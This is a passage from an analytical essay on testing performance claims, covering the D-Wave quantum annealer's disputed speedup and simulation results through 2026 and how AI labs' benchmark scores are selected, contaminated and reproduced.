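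### The critics' own tailored problems

Katzgraber told Aaronson in early 2017 that small changes to D-Wave's problems might defeat matching while preserving the machine's performance. Later that year, Mandrà and Katzgraber made such a change in *A deceptive step towards quantum speedup detection* (2017), multiplying the couplings between cells by an adjustable factor, λ.

When λ is near 1, each cell acts as a single spin, and the problem is again a flat grid. When λ is very large, long chains of qubits running across many cells act as single spins. In between, at around 6 or 7, neither simplification works, and a program that relies on either one goes wrong. At λ = 7, the D-Wave 2000Q was about 100 times faster than Selby's solver and the best general-purpose heuristic, including in problem-by-problem comparisons.

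This is stronger evidence for the machine than D-Wave's own test, because two researchers with a record of defeating such claims had tried to remove the known shortcuts. But the lead is still a constant factor, and Mandrà and Katzgraber found no noticeable improvement in scaling. Their main comparison also counted only annealing time. Each 5-microsecond run needed another 144 microseconds for reset and readout. Including that time would cut a hundredfold lead to about threefold, although using fewer, longer runs recovers some of the loss. They also chose λ to make the problems hard for classical heuristics, so the factor of 100 describes the annealer near its best.

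Albash and Lidar designed their problems so that the best run length would be longer than the machine's minimum. They planted frustrated loops on the grid of cells and added an eight-qubit gadget with a tunnelling barrier to a tenth of the cells. Without the gadgets, the best run length fell below the minimum again.

Albash and Lidar found with 95% confidence that the machine scaled better than simulated annealing, but the result covers only grids from 12 × 12 to 16 × 16 cells, a small range for extending a trend. The comparison was with a version of simulated annealing that flips one spin at a time, and a version that could also flip whole cells scaled significantly better than the machine. Selby's solver scaled better too, as did a purely classical model of the annealer in which each qubit is a rotating arrow that cannot tunnel. Albash and Lidar speculated that classical behaviour dominates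 the machine, with a very small quantum component. They also pointed out that their problems may not be hard, since a polynomial curve fitted the running times better than an exponential one.

### When the classical program is tailored

A classical program can also beat a quantum computer for reasons that have little to do with the claim being tested. Albash and Lidar planted the same answer in every problem, with all spins pointing the same way. A one-line program that prints that answer would "solve" all of their problems instantly. Nobody would count that program as a rival, so a refutation also needs rules about which programs count.

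Matching is a more realistic case. It worked well on D-Wave's 2017 problems but poorly on Albash and Lidar's problems once the gadgets had added local fields. Selby's solver is more general, but it exploits the sparse connections between qubits in the Chimera layout. Mandrà and colleagues warned in 2016 that one of their best general-purpose methods would also be less efficient on densely connected problems. Denchev and colleagues expected denser chips to make such solvers ineffective, though Selby disputed their account of why his solver worked so well. A win on a Chimera problem, whether by a classical solver or the annealer, is therefore weak evidence about what will happen on another layout.

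A tailored test is legitimate evidence that a system can exploit the feature its designer built in. It is evidence about other problems only if someone has shown that those problems share the feature. For either use, I would apply three conditions:

1. The designer publishes the rule that generates the problems, and reports the results on everything the rule produced or explains what was left out. King, Yarkoni and colleagues did this in a second test, for which they generated 50,000 problems and kept the 74 with suitably separated solutions.
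2. Rivals may use anything the designer knew about the class of problem, but not the answers to particular instances.
3. The claim names the class. "Faster than general-purpose heuristics on frustrated cluster loops" survived the matching result, and "faster than classical computers" did not.

The second condition gives the rival too much of an advantage if the claim is about general-purpose software. In that case, both sides should be tested on problems whose structure neither knew beforehand.

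### Which benchmarks an AI lab reports

An AI lab rarely has to design a test that favours its model, because it can choose from the many that already exist. Suppose a lab tests its own model and three equally good competitors on 20 benchmarks. Its model will come first on about five by chance. If the lab publishes only those five results, every number in its table will be accurate, but its model will wrongly appear to be the best of the four.

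A simple check is to compare the lab's table of benchmark results with the one from its previous launch. The lab may have dropped a benchmark because it became too easy or turned out to be faulty, but the lab should say so. Results are better evidence when an outsider fixed the list of benchmarks in advance.

Critics can make the opposite mistake. If someone collects 100 questions that a model got wrong and publishes them as a test, that model scores zero from the start. An equally capable model that fails on different questions might score 40%. The test would help identify what the first model cannot do, but it could not be used to rank the two models.

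### Contaminated and faulty benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training data included its problems or answers. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its 500 tasks come from real bugs in 12 public Python projects, and the original fixes are also public. OpenAI, which created the benchmark in 2024, wrote in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it now considered the benchmark increasingly contaminated.

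Many of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. A model that wrote only correct code and had never seen the original repairs might therefore score only about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so little room remained for legitimate improvement. A score well above 84% would be a reason to suspect that a model had memorized what the tests required.

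The audit also has a selection effect, because OpenAI looked at tasks that models often failed, where faulty tests should be most common. The 59.4% figure is therefore weak evidence about the other tasks, which could have the opposite fault, such as tests that accept broken code.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it too and now estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the older benchmark "Flawed" and uses 484 of its 500 tasks. Old scores on either benchmark can still show that one model was much better than another, if both ran under the same conditions and neither had an advantage from its training data. But they are poor evidence for a lead of two or three points, or for how much of a programmer's work a model can do.

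Training on similar problems can raise a model's test score substantially even if the test problems themselves haven't leaked. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested this with data from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model may have become better at the kind of request Arena users make, but the gain doesn't show an equal improvement in general ability.

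### Who owns the test

Keeping a benchmark private makes contamination less likely, but readers have to trust whoever holds it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines this trade-off. It counts both crowd-voted leaderboards and companies with secret test sets as private evaluators, because each hides some part of the process.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, shows why test makers should disclose who owns the problems. OpenAI had already advertised a high score on the benchmark by January 2025, when it became widely known that the company had funded it and had access to many of its problems. Access does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a lab that can see a test can also use it in less obvious ways, such as deciding which version of a model to release or which skills to work on next. Competitors without access cannot do the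 same, so even an honest score is hard to compare with theirs. Testing on problems the funder has never seen would largely solve this.

### The best of 27 variants

Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, then publish a score for one and withdraw the rest. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in a single month before the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, so they had both first-hand experience of the rules and an interest in the outcome.

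Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and each measured score differs from the truth by a random error with a standard error of 1. The chance that a single score is less than z standard errors too high is Φ(z), the area under the bell curve to the left of z. The chance that all 27 are is:

Φ(z)²⁷

This equals one half when Φ(z) is 0.975, which happens at z = 1.95. The best of the 27 therefore has a 50% chance of looking at least 1.95 standard errors better than it is, and on average it looks 2.00 standard errors better. A single model would have only a 2.5% chance of looking at least 1.95 standard errors better than it is.

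If each variant receives 2,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, one standard error is about 1.1 percentage points of win rate, or about 8 points on Arena's scale.

| Equally good variants tested | Average exaggeration of the best, in standard errors | In Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 19 |

Most of the distortion comes from the first few variants, so a limit on their number has to be strict to help much. Singh and colleagues suggest a maximum of three at a time and a ban on withdrawing scores. The ban would help more, because readers who can see all 27 scores can correct for the selection.

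LMArena, the company behind the leaderboard, rejected much of this criticism. It said that it publishes scores only for released models and that all companies may test several variants. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the bias "vanishes rapidly" because new votes keep arriving. LMArena also promised that if a model's maker had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

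New votes do correct exaggeration caused by luck. If LMArena pools 2,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, an exaggeration of 16 points falls to about 8, and a score based only on new votes would have none. But variants of a model are seldom equally good at winning votes. Suppose their true Arena scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of 27 would then appear about 43 points above average, and about 37 of those points would be real and would remain however many new votes were added. The lab would have found the variant that Arena's voters liked most, perhaps because of its tone or formatting. The programmer Simon Willison made a related objection to LMArena's first reply. He thought it had skipped the main point, which was that companies could still submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best.

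Another, simpler problem with Llama 4 was that the Arena score Meta advertised in April 2025 came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, rather than from the model people could download. Singh and colleagues note that the leaderboard's rules did not guarantee that the two would match. Correcting for luck would not have helped a developer who chose the downloadable model because of that score.

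## Testing a claim from outside: the D-Wave simulation dispute, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, King and colleagues claimed that D-Wave's annealer accurately simulates a certain kind of magnet and that no classical computer can match it in a reasonable time. Outside researchers have mostly accepted the first claim and tested the second. The D-Wave team had published its test problems and reference answers, so anyone could run a classical program on exactly the same problems without access to the machine.

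### The simulation task

As in any annealing run, the machine weakens the transverse field while it strengthens the couplings. When the two are about equally strong, the magnet changes into a spin glass, in which the couplings hold the spins in an irregular pattern. Physicists call this change a quantum phase transition because quantum fluctuations, not heat, drive it.

To find the ground state, researchers cross the transition slowly. King and colleagues crossed it in billionths of a second, too fast for the spins to settle, so the magnet ended in a superposition of many assignments. Each run returned one of them at random. The task is to return assignments with the right probabilities, so a program that always returned the ground state would fail.

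Calculating those probabilities directly means storing a number for every assignment, and 64 spins already have about 18 billion billion assignments. Classical methods for larger problems have to compress this information or approximate it. How well they do depends partly on the lattice, and the team used four main ones:

- The cylinder is a flat square grid with two opposite edges joined. The largest had 324 spins.
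- The diamond lattice is three-dimensional, but each spin has at most four neighbours. The largest had 567 spins.
- The cubic lattice is a three-dimensional grid with a strongly coupled pair of spins, called a dimer, at each point. The largest had 432 spins.
- The biclique has two groups of points, with every point in one group coupled to every point in the other. Each point is again a dimer, and the largest had 96 spins.

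The team also used two kinds of coupling. Fine-grained couplings are random values between −1 and +1, in steps of 1/128 or 1/256 (the papers differ). Two-valued couplings are either −1 or +1, and are harder to simulate because none is weak and correlations between spins spread faster. Longer runs are also harder to simulate because correlations have more time to spread. King and colleagues checked the machine's accuracy in runs of 7 and 20 nanoseconds, and used runs of up to 40 nanoseconds for other measurements.

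Their main measure of accuracy is the correlation error. For each pair of spins, c is the average of the product sᵢsⱼ over many runs. It is +1 if the two spins always agree, −1 if they always differ and 0 if they are unrelated. With c̃ for the true value, the error is:

ε = √( Σ (cᵢⱼ − c̃ᵢⱼ)² / Σ c̃ᵢⱼ² )

Suppose three pairs of spins have true correlations of 0.80, −0.50 and 0.10, and a method gives 0.75, −0.46 and 0.14. The squared differences add up to 0.0057 and the squared true values to 0.90. The error is the square root of their ratio, about 8%. A method that gave zero for every pair would have an error of 100%. The measure covers only pairs, so a method could score well and still get the behaviour of larger groups of spins wrong.

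### Checking small cases and extrapolating to large ones

King and colleagues computed their reference answers using matrix product states, a type of tensor network. The method strings all the spins along a single line, even if the lattice is three-dimensional, and stores a table of numbers for each spin. The size of the tables, called the bond dimension or χ, limits how strongly one part of the line can be linked to the rest. The team increased χ until the answer stopped changing, and treated that answer as correct. Using the Summit and Frontier supercomputers, they could do this for cylinders of up to 64 spins and cubic lattices of up to 54.

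The annealer did well on these small problems. Its error stayed roughly constant as the cylinder, diamond and cubic lattices grew, but rose on the biclique, which the team attributed to the small sizes. In one 36-spin example, the annealer was about as accurate as matrix product states with a χ of 64. The errors were 5.9% and 8.1%, according to *Quantum Advantage* (Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Multiverse Computing, which develops tensor-network software.

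The estimate of millions of years came from extending this comparison:

1. For each small lattice, the team found the χ at which matrix product states were just as accurate as the annealer.
2. They plotted that χ against the area of a cut through the middle of the lattice. It grew exponentially with the area.
3. They extended the line to the largest lattices and converted χ into computing time, which is proportional to Nχ³ for N spins.

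Exponential growth in χ matters so much because the time per spin grows with the cube of χ. If χ doubled with every row added to a square grid, going from 8 rows to 18 would raise χ about 1,000-fold and the time per spin about a billionfold. The required memory also grows, and for the largest problems it would have exceeded Frontier's 700 petabytes.

The trend has a reasonable theoretical basis, but some of the data behind it are thin. For the diamond lattice at 7 nanoseconds there were only two points, and a straight line fits any two points. More importantly, the extrapolation doesn't apply to methods that don't arrange the spins in a line.

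The team tried two such methods. Projected entangled pair states (PEPS) link the tables in the same pattern as the lattice. Neural quantum states use a neural network to calculate the number for any assignment on demand. Both worked well for 2-nanosecond runs. On 64-spin cylinders at 20 nanoseconds, the error of the best PEPS version levelled off well above the annealer's, and larger tables barely reduced it. The neural networks needed too much computation for 7-nanosecond runs.

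Nobody had exact results for the large lattices, so King and colleagues used an indirect check. According to the theory of phase transitions, results from lattices of different widths L should fall on a single curve once the run length is divided by L raised to a power μ, the Kibble-Zurek exponent. This exponent depends only on the broad type of lattice, and physicists had already estimated it. The team measured the Binder cumulant, a statistic that involves groups of four spins as well as pairs, and found exponents consistent with those estimates on all four lattices. This is good evidence that the large simulations follow the right physics, but it is weaker than a check of individual correlations because an approximate method can also produce the right exponent.

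### Two challenges in March 2025

The first challenge came from a group based mainly at the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York. In *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025) linked their tables in the pattern of the lattice, as in PEPS. *Science* published a later version in May 2026.

Their main gain came from using less computation to account for the rest of the network. Updating two neighbouring spins requires calculating how all the others affect them, which is infeasible to do exactly in a large network with loops. Belief propagation approximates it. For each link, the program calculates a "message" that summarises everything on the far side, using the messages that arrive there from other directions. It repeats this until the messages stop changing. The final messages are exact in a network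 without loops, but on a lattice an influence can travel round a loop and return to where it started, and the method then counts it again.

Tindall and colleagues accepted that error during the simulated run, which let them use much larger tables (χ = 32 on the cylinder). They used more accurate methods only at the end, to calculate the correlations. On the cylinder, they passed whole matrix product states around the ring as messages. On the three-dimensional lattices, they added corrections for closed loops up to a certain length.

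Their error was lower than the annealer's on 64-spin cylinders at both 7 and 20 nanoseconds, clearly lower on diamond lattices, and about the same on cubic lattices of up to 54 spins. They used only fine-grained couplings and did not attempt the biclique. For a fixed run length, computing time grew only in proportion to the number of spins. Kshetrimayum and colleagues report that a 50-spin diamond lattice took about an hour, compared with several days for matrix product states on the same type of processor.

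These results showed that a method that needs little computation was accurate on small lattices. They did not by themselves refute the D-Wave team, which had never said that 50 spins were too many to simulate classically. Like King and colleagues, the challengers then had to argue that their method stayed accurate on large lattices. For a 192-spin diamond lattice at 7 nanoseconds, Tindall and colleagues repeated the calculation with larger tables and longer loops. The two sets of 18,336 pair correlations differed by about 2%. This suggests the answer had converged, though the comparison would not reveal an error common to both calculations.

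They also looked for the expected scaling in systems of hundreds of spins. On cylinders, they found an exponent of about 2.75, close to the 2.67 ± 0.29 from the annealer's data. On diamond lattices, they took the exponent from earlier work and showed that their results were consistent with it, but did not make a new estimate.

The second challenge is dated 12 March 2025, the day *Science* published the D-Wave team's paper. *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics* (Mauron and Carleo, 2025) used time-dependent variational Monte Carlo, which approximates the quantum state with a formula that has adjustable parameters. At each small time step, the program uses averages estimated from random samples to adjust the parameters so that the formula follows the laws of quantum mechanics as closely as possible. Their formula had a term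 for every pair of spins and a compressed set of terms for groups of four.

They simulated diamond lattices of up to 128 spins for 7 nanoseconds, with an average error below 7%. Above 50 spins they had no reference answers, so they estimated the error from an internal measure of how far the formula deviated from the exact equations. On smaller lattices, that measure had tracked the correlation error. The calculations took a few days on up to four graphics processors, and the time grew roughly as the cube of the number of spins. If that scaling continued, the Frontier supercomputer could simulate the largest diamond lattice in a few hours.

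### D-Wave's replies

In April 2025, King, Nocera and colleagues (2025) answered both challenges in *Comment on: "Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks"*. They agreed that the new methods improved on the classical state of the art and sometimes had lower errors than the annealer. But they listed much that Tindall and colleagues had left out:

- the biclique
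- two-valued couplings
- runs of up to 40 nanoseconds
- three-dimensional lattices above 54 spins
- the Binder cumulant, and samples of the full state

This was a fair list at the time, and most of it still applies. The point about 54 spins is out of date because the later version of the challenge includes much larger diamond lattices. The D-Wave team added that they had deliberately avoided claiming that two-dimensional lattices were beyond classical methods.

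One of the D-Wave team's objections concerned computing time. Tindall and colleagues' program needed 15.5 seconds of processor time for each pair correlation on a 50-spin lattice. A 567-spin lattice has about 4.3 billion groups of four spins, and the Binder cumulant is an average over at least 300 problems. At 15.5 seconds per group, computing it would take more than 600,000 years on one processor. The D-Wave team acknowledged that there might be faster ways to estimate it, for example from samples, so the calculation doesn't show that estimating the Binder cumulant is impractical. It is still a good reason not to assume that a method is practical because its computing time grows slowly.

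The reply also reported new annealer results on cubic lattices of up to 3,367 spins with two-valued couplings. The exponent was 2.80 ± 0.32, compared with 2.85 in the literature. This is further evidence for the machine, but a challenger to the original paper doesn't have to match these results, because nobody could finish testing the old claim if the vendor could keep adding larger problems to it.

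The D-Wave team objected to Mauron and Carleo that a straight line relating the internal measure to the correlation error was no better justified than a steeper curve. Wiersema's later paper, *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (2026), supports this objection. It reports a strong relationship between the two at 7 nanoseconds but a much less clear one at 20. On 54-spin cubic lattices, the internal measure improved while the true error got worse.

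When *Science* published the Flatiron group's paper, D-Wave (2026) responded with a statement on 26 May. The company called the work a meaningful advance, but said overturning its own result would require covering "the full scope of our demonstration", including the hardest cases and all the measurements. D-Wave's Trevor Lanting said strongly coupled three-dimensional lattices and bicliques "remain beyond the reach of current classical methods".

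Lanting's 2025 claim is about the entire suite of results, so it is reasonable to demand that a challenge cover the whole suite, but that demand doesn't protect a claim about any single lattice.

### The annealer as ground truth

D-Wave's statement relied partly on *Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor* (Nocera, Raymond and colleagues, August 2025). The team, from D-Wave and the University of British Columbia, reversed the usual test by using the annealer to judge belief propagation. They wanted to check a prediction by Tindall and colleagues, who had attributed part of their error on the cubic lattice to loops of three sites. The next larger lattice, with 128 spins, has no such loops, so the error should fall. But a 20-nanosecond run on that lattice was too large for matrix product states to provide a reliable ground truth.

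Nocera and colleagues could measure how much the classical method disagreed with the annealer. To turn this into an estimate of the classical error, they combined the errors like the sides of a right-angled triangle. With D for the disagreement, A for the annealer's error and C for the classical method's error:

D² ≈ A² + C², so C ≈ √(D² − A²)

If the two disagree by 13% and the annealer's error is 5%, the classical method's error is about 12%.

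The formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that the two methods' errors are unrelated. If both made the same mistakes, they would agree with each other and the formula would miss the shared error. Nocera and colleagues tested the first assumption on problems with known answers and found a typical correlation of only 0.07 between the errors. The second assumption is that the annealer's error stays about the same as the lattice grows. The team took the error value from the largest lattice they could check, which had 54 spins, and cited earlier results on square lattices of up to 90 spins.

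The second assumption matters little when the classical method is much worse than the annealer. In the example above, if the annealer's error were really 7%, the classical error would still be about 11%. But if the two disagree by only 7.1%, an annealer error of 5% gives a classical error of 5%, whereas an annealer error of 6.5% gives a classical error of 2.9%, making the classical method much more accurate.

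The formula estimated the median classical error well on 54-spin cubic lattices, where the true error was known, although its estimates for individual problems varied. At 128 spins and 20 nanoseconds, the estimated classical error was flat for fine-grained couplings and rose for two-valued ones, when it had been predicted to fall.

The clearest results came from small lattices and did not depend on the formula. As runs got longer, errors grew for both the annealer and belief propagation, but much faster for belief propagation, especially with two-valued couplings. The loop corrections helped less and less, and in the most extreme cases they increased the error. With the strongest correlations, the classical answers were worse than random guesses.

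Using the annealer as a referee is useful because there may be no other reference at these sizes. It also makes the machine's accuracy more open to challenge, since a better classical method that consistently disagreed with it would be evidence against it. There are still several reasons for caution:

- The vendor's researchers ran their rival's program. They used the public code and the same table sizes as Tindall and colleagues, but they changed how often it updated the messages. To save time, they also treated the two spins in each dimer as identical. That was close to true on average, but some pairs with two-valued couplings had a correlation of only 0.7.
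- The annealer is not fully independent of classical methods. The team matches its run lengths to those of the ideal model by comparing its results with matrix product states on 24-spin lattices.
- The accuracy of the annealer on large lattices is half of D-Wave's original claim. A formula that assumes it can't also be used to prove it.

The last problem would be smaller with a third method. If the three methods' errors are unrelated, their three pairwise disagreements are enough to work out the size of each method's error. For example, if the annealer differs from classical method 1 by 13.0% and from method 2 by 7.8%, and the two classical methods differ by 13.4%, then the annealer's squared error is half of 13.0² + 7.8² − 13.4², which gives an error of about 5%. People who compare atomic clocks use the same calculation. It doesn't require the annealer's accuracy to be constant, but the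 two classical methods may share errors if they use similar approximations.

### New results from June to November 2026

The biclique was D-Wave's best remaining case in May 2026. Every point in it has so many neighbours that the tables of a lattice-shaped tensor network become impossibly large. A few weeks later, Dries Sels, one of Tindall's co-authors, replied with a method that uses no such tables. *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses* (Sels, 2026) replaces each qubit with a classical arrow that rotates in response to the field and the neighbouring arrows. The arrows start in partly random directions to imitate quantum uncertainty, and the program averages over many such starts.

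Sels compared the method with exact results on bicliques of 8 to 16 qubits. For short and intermediate runs, its estimates of how strongly each problem's spins had frozen correlated more than 99% with the exact values. Agreement was a few percent worse for the longest runs but improved as the bicliques got larger. On bicliques of up to 64 qubits, with runs of up to 40 nanoseconds, Sels obtained a Kibble-Zurek exponent of 5.96 from the Binder cumulant, where theory predicts 6. The method requires little enough computation to be used on tens of thousands of qubits.

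This result is strong for the biclique's overall behaviour but weaker for its details. Sels did not report the correlation error and left out the dimers, arguing that they are a feature of D-Wave's hardware, not of the problem. The result also shows that the exponent is a limited test of accuracy. If rotating classical arrows can produce the right exponent, so can a machine whose individual correlations are only roughly right.

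In July, a German group re-examined neural networks, one of the methods that the D-Wave team had rejected. In *Comment on "Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation"*, Krinitsin, Alert and colleagues (2026) traced part of the networks' apparent error to sampling noise. King and colleagues had estimated each correlation from a million samples, which leaves a random error of about 0.001. In short runs, the correlations between distant spins are smaller than that, so they can't be distinguished from the noise.

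The noise on each pair is tiny, but a 64-spin lattice has 2,016 pairs. If the squares of their true correlations add up to 4, noise of 0.001 on every pair would produce a correlation error of about 2%, even if the simulation were perfect. Successive samples from this kind of program also tend to resemble one another. If only one in ten were effectively independent, the error would be about 7%, similar to the annealer's total error in the 36-spin example.

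Krinitsin and colleagues varied the number of samples and fitted the results to:

ε = √( systematic part + noise part / number of samples )

The systematic part of the error, which would remain even with unlimited samples, was below the annealer's error at 7 nanoseconds. This reverses the original finding, but the group tested only one problem, on the easiest lattice, and didn't try 20 nanoseconds. The group also found a flaw in how an early version of Wiersema's simulations calculated the final errors, and Wiersema then corrected it.

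Wiersema co-authored the D-Wave team's paper before joining the Flatiron Institute. The study, dated 3 September 2026, is the first of these challenges to cover all four lattices at both 7 and 20 nanoseconds. It uses the same general method as Mauron and Carleo, with a more flexible formula and better sampling. On lattices small enough to have a ground truth, its error was typically around 5%, about the same as the annealer's. The method performed worst on the larger cubic lattices.

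Wiersema had no ground truth for a 72-spin biclique at 20 nanoseconds, and compared the classical simulation's result with the annealer's instead. The two differed by about 7.6%. By the triangle formula, unrelated errors of 5% in each would produce a difference of 7.1%. The observed difference is therefore about what one would expect from two fairly accurate methods, and supports both the simulation and the machine.

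Wiersema's simulations took hundreds of hours on graphics processors, whereas the annealer needs seconds. The time for the slowest step grows roughly as N⁶, where N is the number of spins, so it would take about 7,500 times as long for 567 spins as for 128. Under Mauron and Carleo's N³ scaling, it would take about 90 times as long. Wiersema concludes that the largest problems still require too much computation to be practical with this version of the method, and did not test two-valued couplings.

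*When Do Quantum Correlations Matter for Quantum Annealing?* (November 2026) uses a 20 × 20 spin glass to compare a D-Wave annealer with a numerical method that leaves out quantum correlations. It measures how much energy above the ground state remains after runs of different lengths, and finds no distinct scaling advantage for the annealer. This doesn't affect the claim about accurate simulation. But King and colleagues had suggested that dynamics too hard to simulate could lead to an advantage in optimisation, and that apparently didn't happen in this two-dimensional case.

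### What outsiders have reproduced

An independent replication is a test by people the vendor neither employs nor directs. It is partial if it covers only some of the claimed cases. In this dispute, outsiders repeated the simulations with classical programs, so "reproduced" means that a classical program has given results of similar quality.

| Lattice | Couplings | Run length | Spins | Quantity | Classical results |
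|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | Fine-grained | 7 and 20 ns | Up to 64 | Pair correlations | Tindall and colleagues beat the annealer; Wiersema roughly matched it |
| Cylinder | Fine-grained | Several | Up to 324 | Exponent, from pairs | Tindall and colleagues matched it |
| Diamond | Fine-grained | 7 and 20 ns | Up to 50 | Pair correlations | Tindall and colleagues beat the annealer; Wiersema roughly matched it on up to 32 spins |
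| Diamond | Fine-grained | 7 ns | 128 and 192 | Pair correlations | Mauron and Carleo (128) and Tindall and colleagues (192), with internal checks only |
| Cubic | Fine-grained | 7 and 20 ns | Up to 54 | Pair correlations | Tindall and colleagues roughly matched the annealer; Wiersema did less well on the larger sizes |
| Biclique | Fine-grained | 7 and 20 ns | Up to 36 | Pair correlations | Wiersema roughly matched the annealer |
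| Biclique | Fine-grained | 20 ns | 72 | Pair correlations | Wiersema came within 7.6% of the annealer |
| Biclique without dimers | Fine-grained | Up to 40 ns | Up to 64 | Binder cumulant and exponent | Sels matched the theory |
| Diamond and cubic | Either kind | Up to 40 ns | Up to 567 and 432 | Binder cumulant | Not reproduced |
| All four | Two-valued | Up to 40 ns | Too many for matrix product states | Pair correlations | Not reproduced |

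Some rows count more against D-Wave's claim than others. Matrix product states could already handle the smallest lattices, so those rows mainly show that the newer methods can be trusted. The rows for larger lattices bear directly on the claim, but there both sides depend on indirect evidence. Tindall and colleagues infer from small cases and internal checks that their 192-spin results are accurate, much as King and colleagues did for the annealer's results.

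### What remains of the two claims

In March 2024, King and colleagues wrote that no known approach could match the annealer's accuracy in a reasonable time. That is no longer true for cylinders and diamond lattices with fine-grained couplings, at least for pair correlations at the sizes and run lengths in the table. For cubic lattices and bicliques with fine-grained couplings, known methods work on small problems, but nobody has shown that they work on the largest ones. The claim still stands for two-valued couplings in three dimensions, but it has been tested less there. The only new method anyone has reported trying is belief propagation, which D-Wave's own researchers tested.

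The claim holds up better as a statement about March 2024. The loop corrections that Tindall and colleagues used in three dimensions first appeared in a paper posted that September. The biclique is an exception because physicists had been using Sels's type of method on spins since 2015, though apparently nobody had tried it on this problem. In 2024, the method might have reproduced the biclique's exponent, but perhaps would not have matched the annealer's accuracy on individual correlations.

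The narrower claim in *Science*, that several leading approximate methods could not match the annealer, has almost entirely held up. Nobody has disputed that the computing resources needed for matrix product states grow steeply. Krinitsin and colleagues' result weakens the case that neural networks could not match the annealer, but only for one problem on a cylinder.

The stronger claim, that classical computers cannot do what the annealer does, is false for some of the problems King and colleagues included and unsupported for the rest. Several of the gaps closed within 18 months. The two-valued problems may be much harder, because their correlations spread quickly and methods that rely on short loops fail on them. But Wiersema's method does not rely on loops, and an obvious next test is to run it on a two-valued cubic lattice small enough to have a ground truth.

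The annealer is also still much faster than the one classical method that has covered all four lattices. A physicist who wants the Binder cumulant needs results for at least 300 random problems. Wiersema's program would need a few hundred processor-hours for each problem, or around 100,000 in total, while the annealer could produce the samples in minutes or hours. The annealer may therefore be the better tool for that physicist even if it turns out that a classical computer can solve every problem.

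## Repeating an AI lab's benchmark result

Outsiders who want to repeat an AI lab's benchmark score have to run the lab's own model, usually on computers the lab controls, whereas D-Wave's challengers did not need its machine. If the outsiders get a lower score, the lab may have exaggerated, or the two tests may have differed in ways nobody wrote down.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and gave the model's score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the company had funded. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen as saying that o3 could get "over 25%" in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question. The next-best model had solved 2% of the problems.

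OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Crouse's *OpenAI's o3* (2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own results two days later. The released model solved about 10% of the benchmark's problems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* adds that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's.

At least three things had changed between the two tests:

- The model was different. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was not the same model and came only with smaller compute settings.
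- OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness and more test-time compute. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests both as explanations, but Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests and could not confirm either.
- OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

The change of problems probably did not cause the whole gap. A model that solved a quarter of the 180 problems would have solved 45. If the later set contained all 180, the model would have scored 15.5% even if it had failed every added problem. Outsiders could not separate the effects of the model and the compute because they could run only the released version. OpenAI's figure may well have been accurate for the system it tested, but it was a bad guide to what customers would get.

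Both scores also come from a version of the test with many faults. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, leaving 295 in the main set and 43 in Tier 4, a harder set added in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That score matches 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

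### How to run the test again

An outsider can copy only the settings that the lab discloses. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked about 102,000 published results for the basic settings needed to run a test again, such as the maximum length of the model's output, and found that 96.5% of them lacked at least one. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the lab and an outsider had published results. On average, the outsiders disclosed 17% of the basic settings and the labs disclosed none.

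The tester therefore has to choose many settings and should write them down before the first run.

1. Obtain the same model. Record its exact version, its effort setting, the date and the company that hosts it. If another company has to host the model, test that service on public problems first. Epoch AI did this with DeepSeek-V3.2, which it ran elsewhere to protect FrontierMath's private problems, and found that the model did equally well there.
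2. Fix the harness and the budget. Epoch AI found that the harness alone could change GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The lab's own harness is the right one for checking the lab's number, and a shared harness is better for ranking models. The budget should be large enough that models seldom run out. Epoch AI raised its FrontierMath limit tenfold in November 2025 because models increasingly exceeded the old one.
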